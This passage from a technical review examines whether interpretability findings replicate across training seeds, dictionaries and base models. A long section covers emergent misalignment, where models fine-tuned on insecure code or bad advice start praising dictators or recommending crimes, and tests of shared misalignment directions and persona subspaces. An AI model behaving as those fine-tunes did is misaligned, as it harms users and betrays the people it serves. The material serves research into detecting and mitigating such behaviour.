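Runs with similar scores also often get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to individual multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. Such disagreements are real differences in behaviour that one could try to explain with a difference claim.

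The same study trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and concludes that representations remain similar across seeds. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the study measured angles only between a run's probes at successive checkpoints, not between probes from different runs. The probes reached similar scores in every run, which shows that the runs hold similar amounts of linguistic information, but the runs could do so with quite different geometries.

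### Five ways in which mechanisms can match

Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one run can correspond to a mechanism in another.

| Correspondence | What matches between runs |
|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does |
| Developmental | When in training it appears |
| Positional | Its layer, counted from the start or as a share of the model's depth |
| Relational | Which other components it works with |
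| Configurational | Its region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

Induction heads meet several of these standards. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. These heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and depend on another head that attends to the previous token.

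Trott argues that only the functional match is strictly necessary for two components to count as implementing the same function. The other four strengthen the case or describe how the runs differ. A claim about geometry concerns the configurational match, while a claim that the model uses that geometry concerns the functional match, so ten runs could all have a circle in their activations although only some of them use it. Because the coordinates of separate runs don't correspond, a test for a configurational match has to compare distances or shapes, or first fit a map between the runs' coordinates.

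### Heads that look at the previous token

In Trott's own test, previous-token heads matched across seeds better in their timing than in their position. For each attention head, Trott computed the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a text of n tokens. A head that gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 of its attention in a four-token text scores 0.8. Trott scored the heads on ten short stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each run.

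The scores rose between about step 512 and step 2,000 of 143,000. Their curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Trott also used only 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps, so the timing after that point is only approximate.

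In the smallest model, which has six layers, the head appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Larger models had higher peak scores, but this may be partly because the maximum is taken over more heads. The model with 410 million parameters has 384 heads and the smallest has 24, so the larger model's best head would tend to score higher even if heads in the two models were alike on average.

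Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not remove any of them, so none of these runs tests the functional match, the one Trott considers necessary.

### Heads that help with ambiguous words

"Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". *Start Making Sense(s)* measures how well a model separates such senses. It takes the model's activations for the ambiguous word in two sentences and checks whether the distance between those activations predicts how related people judge the two meanings to be. In the main run of the smallest Pythia, this distance explains 15% of the variation in human ratings, compared with about 60% in the best of the larger models.

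The score improved sharply at similar checkpoints in all nine further seeds of the smallest model. It is computed from activations, but the study also tested output, by comparing the probability of phrases like "wooden beam" with that of "beam wooden". The ability to distinguish the two orders also developed at similar times across seeds. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

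That may not be independent support for Trott's result, because the two studies may have found the same heads. They used the same nine runs, and in the main test sentences the clarifying word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head will always attend to it. In the main run, the head with the strongest attention to the clarifying word attended to it somewhat more than to preceding tokens in general. But when the researchers inserted "kind of" or "sort of" between the two words, this head mostly attended to "of". Another head in the same layer kept attending to the clarifying word.

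In the main run, the study tested function by disabling the two heads, which lowered the score by about a fifth more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. It replicated the timing and a pattern of attention across seeds, but did not repeat this ablation or the test with inserted words in the other nine seeds. The claim that the model uses these heads therefore still rests on one run at this size.

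### When runs agree in their predictions

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of PolyPythias runs. They used five of the ten seeds at each model size and averaged the KL divergence between pairs of runs over 4,662 tokens of text. Agreement between runs went through four phases.

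| Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that suit the context, for the first time | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | The same, with growing accuracy | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

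The models' predictions improved throughout, even between steps 256 and 2,000, when the runs became less alike. The runs of the smallest models never converged again and ended about as different from each other as they had started.

Trott's previous-token heads appear during the phase of sharp divergence. The runs develop the same kind of head on the same schedule while their predictions diverge, so a shared mechanism with shared timing does not guarantee shared behaviour. Fehlauer and colleagues find that agreement between runs starts to recover at about the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. They did not intervene on the heads, so the only evidence for this so far is the timing.

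Agreement between runs also depends on the kind of word. Runs finish close together on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", and further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they finish further apart than they began. Studies of truth directions often use the names of cities and countries, which are nouns and mostly rare. If the pattern holds for such names, these studies test models on the words where a new seed makes the most difference.

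Seed 3, one of the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues chose, is an outlier at 410 million parameters and is in four of the ten possible pairs at that size. Without it, the largest models would probably have agreed more.

### Ten runs and 45 pairs

Unlike these studies, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the distances between activations across seeds. It uses small two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. Some models learned to predict the next token. Others learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, either from the right answers or from rewards. Each kind of training had ten runs that differed only in their starting weights.

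Yang and colleagues used RSA to compare all 45 pairs of runs on 288 phrases and sentences. They also used brain scans of 102 adults learning the same language to map where in the brain the distances between patterns of activity matched those in a model, and checked whether different runs gave the same map.

| Training | RSA between runs, layers 1 and 2 | Agreement between brain maps, layers 1 and 2 | Runs with a significant brain match |
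|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.87 and 0.86 | 10 of 10 |
| Judging grammar from right answers | 0.76 and 0.78 | 0.11 and 0.13 | 4 of 10 |
| Judging grammar from rewards | 0.73 and 0.70 | – | 0 of 10 |

The geometry is fairly reproducible across random seeds. Giving every model the same sentences does not fully explain the similarity, because a prediction model and a grammar model given the same 288 items correlated at only about 0.08.

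The finding was less reproducible than the geometry it was built on. The grammar models trained on right answers had the most consistent distances, yet their brain maps hardly agreed. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation unshared, and the match with the brain may depend on that part. From the main run alone, Yang and colleagues would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which layer matters. In that run, this kind of model matched the brain more strongly in layer 2 than in layer 1, but when they averaged the distances over ten runs, the match was significant in layer 1 and not in layer 2.

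The same could happen when researchers relate geometry to a model's behaviour. If they claim that a pattern of distances predicts some behaviour, a replicator has to measure that relationship again in each new run, even when the distances barely change.

### When the instrument has a seed too

Some differences between runs come from the tool that reads the activations. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

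h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K.

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the K directions in the dictionary, and nearly all the z's are zero for any one activation. Researchers call the directions features and give them labels such as "percent signs after numbers". Training a dictionary also starts from random weights, so it has its own seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same layer of the same Pythia model, with the same text in the same order. They paired the features of one dictionary with those of the other to maximise overall similarity, once using the weights that detect a feature and once using the direction that it adds. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

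Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained from different random seeds. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to label may still be missing from a dictionary trained from another seed.

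Replicators need these numbers as a baseline. Suppose someone trains a model twice, fits a dictionary to each run and finds that 40% of the features match. Two dictionaries fitted to a single run might match no better, so this result alone wouldn't show that the runs represent different things. The baseline has to come from the same kind of dictionary, because agreement was lower for larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for an older design than for the one Paulo and Belrose mainly used.

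Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same seed. Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of dictionaries for different layers of the Gemma 2 models, and its makers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers in this collection. Paulo and Belrose think the study's positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

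A low match between features doesn't have to mean that the dictionaries found different structure. Suppose one dictionary covers a four-dimensional part of the space with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another covers it with

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

Every cosine between the two sets is ½ or −½, so they have no matches under the 0.7 rule, even though they span the same space.

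In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that something like this happens. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one reappears in a separately trained dictionary. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. In an artificial model whose true features they knew, separate dictionaries recovered the same subspace but divided it into different features.

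This is fairly good news for replication, because the features most likely to matter for a use claim are also the most likely to reappear, and a replicator can compare or ablate whole subspaces when single features don't match. Many unstable features could still have a large effect together. Difference-of-means vectors avoid this instability, since the same activations always give the same averages.

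### Three retrained detectors

When a replication retrains both the model and the dictionary, we can't tell which of them caused a change. Angdembay (2026) retrained both in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, using language models fine-tuned to flag unusual days in simulated workplace logs. The explanation for a flag consists of five dictionary features. To test it, Angdembay removed the features and compared the effect on the model's predictions with that of a control edit that was as close as possible to the removal but left the five features unchanged.

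The meaning of "close" depends on the weight given to each coordinate of the activation. Angdembay found that a small change in this weighting, chosen with knowledge of the result, can erase the difference between removal and control, while random changes of the same size barely affect it. The replication tested whether the same was true of three detectors retrained from new seeds, each with its own dictionary and its own five features. Each seed had to pass two tests fixed in advance. One required at least ten cases with an effect large enough to measure under each of two standard weightings.

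| Seed | Cases with a usable control, out of 600 | Cases with a large enough effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 67 | 4 and 3 | Uninformative |
| 44 | 73 | 13 and 11 | Replicated |
| 45 | 64 | 8 and 9 | Uninformative |

One of the three seeds, seed 44, replicated under the declared rule. Seeds 43 and 45 had too few usable cases to count as either replications or failures. The few measurable effects in seed 45 were even more fragile than those in seed 44.

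The number of usable cases may be the more important result. The original detector had 196, about three times as many as any of the new ones, so the run that produced the finding seems to have been unusually easy to test. The difference could come from the detectors or from their dictionaries. Training several dictionaries on one detector would show how much of the variation comes from the dictionary alone.

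All of these detectors also started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, so the replication tests whether the finding holds after repeating the fine-tuning, but not the pretraining.

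## Fine-tuning again on different data: emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model again on different data takes much less compute than repeating its pretraining. Researchers have used it to test an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The explanation is that different harmful datasets move the model's activations in nearly the same direction, and that this causes the misbehaviour.

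### The behaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 pre-registered ones.

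In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps nonsense out of the count.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Many of the studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

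W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices with few numbers to train. Full fine-tuning changes every weight instead.

### One direction for several datasets

Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of one Qwen2.5 model on different harmful datasets and computed a difference-of-means vector for misalignment in each. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one vector at every layer cut misaligned answers in one version from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it from versions trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

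The cosines support a claim about the geometry of the model's representations, and the ablations support the claim that the model uses the direction. If both claims held in general, a developer could find the direction once and remove it from any later fine-tune of the same model.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. They fine-tuned two open models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One dataset contained statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code, so the model learned to write a function that returns the same bad advice.

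| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
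| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Medical advice agrees better with statements of taste than with the same medical advice in another format. Training on the code version also produced less misaligned behaviour than training on the conversational version, with an average drop of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spreads easily to new subjects when the task stays the same, but much less to new tasks.

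Li and colleagues then tested whether an ablation from one version of Olmo would work in another. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code version's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that removing one shared direction would reduce misalignment in any fine-tune. It's harder to say why misalignment rose. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so the code direction may carry something that restrains misalignment in the medical fine-tune. Removing any direction that the model relies on might also raise misalignment, and Li and colleagues do not report the misalignment rate after removing a random direction for comparison.

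*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. In an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it compares the three main directions associated with insecure code to the three associated with toxic text. The first direction for toxic text closely resembles the second for insecure code. This suggests some shared structure, although there were nine pairs in which to find a match.

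### Does the direction predict which answers go wrong?

Li and colleagues also tested a difference claim by adding random tokens to the end of eight questions, which barely changes their meaning but can change how often a fine-tuned model misbehaves. If the misalignment direction accounts for these changes, activations further along it should come with worse answers. The average correlation between the two was 0.69 in Qwen3.5-27B, 0.34 in Qwen2.5-32B and −0.06 in Gemma 3 27B. For paraphrased questions, it was between 0.15 and 0.24 in all three models.

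Across a wider set of 822 prompts, they predicted misbehaviour from the original model's activations alone, by measuring how far each prompt's activation lay from the average for the training data. Prompts further from this average tended to get less misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in the layer where the relationship was strongest. For the advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which might leave more room for a harmful answer.

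In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Where misalignment appears therefore seems to depend largely on the original model.

### How rescaling changes the angles

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less agreement between datasets in Qwen2.5 models. Before comparing directions, they whitened the activations, rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

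Suppose two misalignment vectors are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. But if activations in general have a standard deviation of 20 along the first coordinate and 1 along the others, the 10 in each vector is only half a standard deviation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is only 0.2.

After whitening, the insecure-code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs among the four datasets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from the same code dataset but different fine-tuning seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the seed explains little of the difference between datasets. The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after.

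These results don't follow the split between advice and code, since insecure code and medical advice are the closest pair and two advice datasets are among the furthest apart. The studies used different models and measures, and Drake and Eberstadt took the code direction from a LoRA model and the other directions from fully fine-tuned models. Neither the raw nor the whitened cosine is the correct measure, because angles can change without affecting a model's outputs.

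Interventions avoid this problem. In a model trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8% by removing the model's own direction. Removing a random direction or one derived from insecure code did not reduce them. So in both Olmo and Qwen, a direction from insecure code did not reduce the misalignment caused by medical advice.

### Shared attention heads

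Similar directions could still come from different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for common attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on one of the advice datasets. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned version into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activation towards misalignment.

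Three heads were among the top five of 368 in every version. The chance that three random sets of five heads would all share even one head is less than 1 in 1,000. To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
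| Fine-tuned version | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads matter in all three versions, though less in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. It also replaced two other heads in each version along with the three shared ones, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the shared heads.

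Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the shared heads are interchangeable by moving their outputs between versions. They measured how strongly each version preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, heads from another version restored 59% to 119% of the effect that a version's own heads had. This is good evidence that the heads function similarly on fixed text, but they did not test whether the swap works when the model writes its own answers.

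Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical version. Using the same answers may have made the versions look more alike. The study also didn't include a version trained on code, where the directions differ most.

### Updates to a common starting point

All the versions in a study like this start from the same model, which is a more basic reason for them to agree. Nadaf points out that Soligo and colleagues varied the data and the training method but not the base model. The updates that converged were therefore all made to the same model.

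Suppose the difference between the original model's representations of misaligned and aligned answers is a vector of length 3. Each fine-tune adds its own change of length 1, at right angles to that vector and to the other changes. The difference vectors of any two fine-tunes then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, even though the changes have nothing in common. The same problem affects attention heads. If a head already writes along the misalignment direction in the original model, it is likely to rank highly in every fine-tune.

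One remedy is to compare the changes that training made. Nadaf compared the updates in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on advice and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random updates of matching form. The agreement therefore does not come only from a difference already present in the starting model. The updates may still agree because the same starting weights make the same change easiest to learn. Training more versions of this model would not show whether another model would change in the same way.

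In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on insecure code. Syed then counted how many of each model's answers to 115 prompts unrelated to coding contained unwanted code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this number by 21 to 51. Random directions of equal length had almost no effect, except in Gemma, where the result depended on which random direction Syed used.

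Syed then used linear maps to carry directions between models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by 13 to 46. Gemma's direction reduced it by 43 in Qwen, compared with 38 for Qwen's own direction. But random or perpendicular directions of equal length had comparable effects, so these reductions are not evidence that the models share a direction.

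This failure doesn't rule one out either. Armstrong and colleagues found that a map loses directions that the prompts used to fit it don't cover, and Syed had only 115. Unwanted code is also a narrow measure and could reflect a coding habit more than general misalignment.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf argues that the common starting point is part of the explanation. On this account, bad advice is evidence about what kind of author is writing, and fine-tuning makes the model adopt that author's character on every subject. If so, the model should represent the character before any harmful fine-tuning.

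Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Only the prompt changed, so differences in the model's activations on the answers must come from the prompts. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference in each.

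On average, these persona subspaces overlap at 0.513, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, which makes the ratio of 657 between the persona and random scores less impressive. Only about 18% of the structure shared by the persona subspaces lies within the structure shared by the style subspaces, which is a more useful result.

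Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, or added it to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added, without fine-tuning | 0.0% to 45.4%, rising with strength |

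Adding the subspace is the more convincing test, because adding a random vector of equal length caused no misalignment. The removal result is ambiguous, because removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may therefore have blocked everything the model would have learned from the fine-tuning data, including the misalignment. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after training, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared.

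Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted a multiple of the misalignment direction while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. They suggest that the model compensated by learning to move further along the direction. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can offset a subtraction but not the removal of a coordinate.

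All of Nadaf's evidence comes from one model that had already been trained as an assistant. This evidence shows that the persona subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that pretraining created it.

### How firmly the behaviour replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Three others showed a significant increase with only one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B have 671 and 235 billion parameters, far more than the models in which researchers have studied the direction.

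The training method also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22%. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the original control failed. Training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on the same code presented as educational produced 4.5% to 8.0%.

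Surface features of the data can change the conclusion too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

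Nadaf notes that the longer answers were in a dataset that Rao and colleagues had made. The problem therefore affects their apparent cure more than the original finding. They also looked for a sharp turn in the path of the LoRA weights, which an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a turn at around step 200 of the first round, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point.

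*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A single direction might then explain only what these behaviours have in common.

A mechanism cannot replicate more often than the behaviour it explains. If 40% of fine-tunes become misaligned, and the proposed direction is responsible in 90% of those, the explanation holds in only 36% of fine-tunes. Studies that examine only the misaligned models will report the 90%. Drake and Eberstadt, for example, had to leave one of four seeds out of a steering test because its model gave too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. The geometry itself can still appear without the behaviour, as Nadaf's persona subspace does in a model that gives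 no misaligned answers.

### What remains of the convergence claim

The claim is strongest when one base model is fine-tuned on several kinds of bad advice. Raw cosines are often near 0.8, the updates are similar, and Soligo and colleagues could reduce misalignment by ablating a direction from another dataset. The low whitened cosines are still a reason for doubt, but the ablations are stronger evidence.

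The claim doesn't extend to insecure code, the dataset that started this research. Drake and Eberstadt found that random halves of their data gave nearly the same code direction, so noise is unlikely to explain their result, although weak misalignment after code training might make the direction harder to estimate. There is still no good evidence that different base models share a direction that controls misalignment. Each model may have a persona that bad advice can activate, but testing this requires finding and removing that persona's direction separately in each model, with the same data and a broad measure of misbehaviour.

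## Comparing many behaviours: which geometric measures predict steering

Studies of emergent misalignment follow one kind of behaviour through several datasets and models. Other studies take dozens of behaviours, measure a geometric property of each and how well steering changes that behaviour, and correlate the two. This tests whether some behaviours are easier to steer than others because of how the model represents them.

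### Why dozens of behaviours are better than one

Suppose a model's activations for honest and dishonest answers form two tight clusters, and adding the vector between them makes the model more honest. The tidy geometry may be why steering worked, but steering might have worked just as well with overlapping clusters. To find out, researchers also need to test whether steering fails on behaviours with untidy geometry. Jeong's comparison of emotion geometry and compliance could not do this because it used a single pair of models.

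Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each behaviour has a set of questions with two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For short-sightedness, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from 250 questions and added it while the model answered 500 others. For each question x, they measured how steering changed

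m(x) = score of the matching answer − score of the opposite answer.

Steering moved m in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, so there was plenty of variation for a geometric measure to predict.

One measure tested was directional agreement. Each question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Suppose two questions give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). The steering vector is then (4, 0), and the agreement is 0.97. If the differences are instead (4, 8) and (4, −8), the steering vector is the same, but the agreement is only 0.45.

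Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The same was true of behaviours whose two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

### Results that seem to conflict

Two later studies used the same design and reached very different conclusions.

| | Behaviours and models | Geometric measure | Measure of steering | Correlation |
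|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 36 in one Llama model | Directional agreement; overlap along the vector | Change in preference between two answers | Significant for both |
| Bas and Novak | 50 in one Llama model | Separation between positive and negative examples | Score for the trait in written answers | −0.045 |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38 datasets in six models | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in preference per unit of steering strength | 0.76 |

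Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits, writing styles, misbehaviour, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait. Bas and Novak expected behaviours with a larger separation to be easier to steer, but found no relationship (p = 0.756).

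Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also tested directional agreement, using six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.63 and 0.82 in every model. This is the best replication so far of the Llama 2 result, although 26 of the 38 datasets come from the collection Braun and colleagues used.

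*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that became public in 2026, reports the same predictors in more detail. It uses the same model and 36 datasets as the earlier paper, so it adds analysis but is not an independent replication.

### Distance and spread

Part of the conflict may come from measuring distance without measuring spread. Suppose two behaviours each have a group of activations for matching answers and another for opposite answers, and the activations vary along only one line. Braun measures separation with the discriminability index,

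d′ = gap / √[(variance of one group + variance of the other) / 2],

where the gap is the distance between the two averages along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai use the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = gap² / (variance of one group + variance of the other).

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 8 | 4 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 8 | 1 |
| d′ | 8 / 8 = 1 | 4 / 1 = 4 |
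| SNR | 64 / (64 + 64) = 0.5 | 16 / (1 + 1) = 8 |
| Activations on the wrong side of the midpoint, if both groups are bell-shaped | 31% | 2% |

By distance alone, A looks twice as well separated as B. In fact its two groups overlap heavily, while B's hardly touch.

The two formulas rank behaviours the same way in one dimension, where SNR is half the square of d′. They can disagree in more dimensions, because d′ counts only the spread along the steering vector, while SNR counts the spread in every direction. If B's activations also have a standard deviation of 10 at right angles to the gap, B's d′ is still 4, but its SNR falls to 16/202, or 0.08, which is lower than A's. A replicator who swaps one formula for the other may therefore get a different ranking.

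Bhattarai and Alhanai tested how much the spread matters by correlating steerability with the squared gap alone, using the 26 datasets about personality and attitudes.

| Model | Squared gap alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the gap alone does not predict steering, which agrees with their result. Dividing the gap by the spread gives a correlation of 0.70, so they might have found a relationship if they had included the spread.

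But that explanation is incomplete. When Bhattarai and Alhanai used ranks instead of raw values, the squared gap alone had a correlation of 0.49 with steerability in Llama 3.1 8B, while Bas and Novak's rank correlation was −0.12. Braun found that the more steerable behaviours in Llama 2 tended to have larger differences between the activations for the two answers. So distance can carry some information about steerability even in Llama models.

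Some of that information may be trivial, because neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai rescaled their steering vectors to a common length. A behaviour with a larger gap therefore also gets a stronger intervention at the same nominal strength. In the example, A's vector is twice as long as B's. A replication that gave all vectors the same length would show whether good separation makes a direction more effective or only coincides with a stronger intervention.

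### How much the null result and the 0.76 can support

Bas and Novak's test leaves out the spread, and its separation measure may not be geometric. Their paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. If they used trait scores, the null result isn't about geometry, and their regression gives some evidence that they did. A slope of −0.055 with a correlation of −0.045 implies that the final trait scores vary only about 1.2 times as much as the separation measure, as one would expect if both were scores out of 100.

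They also correlated separation with the score after steering, not with the change steering caused. A model that is already agreeable will score highly for agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. The type of behaviour may have mattered more than any difference in separation, since steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24. This rules out a strong relationship between separation and the score after steering, but those may not be the right quantities to compare.

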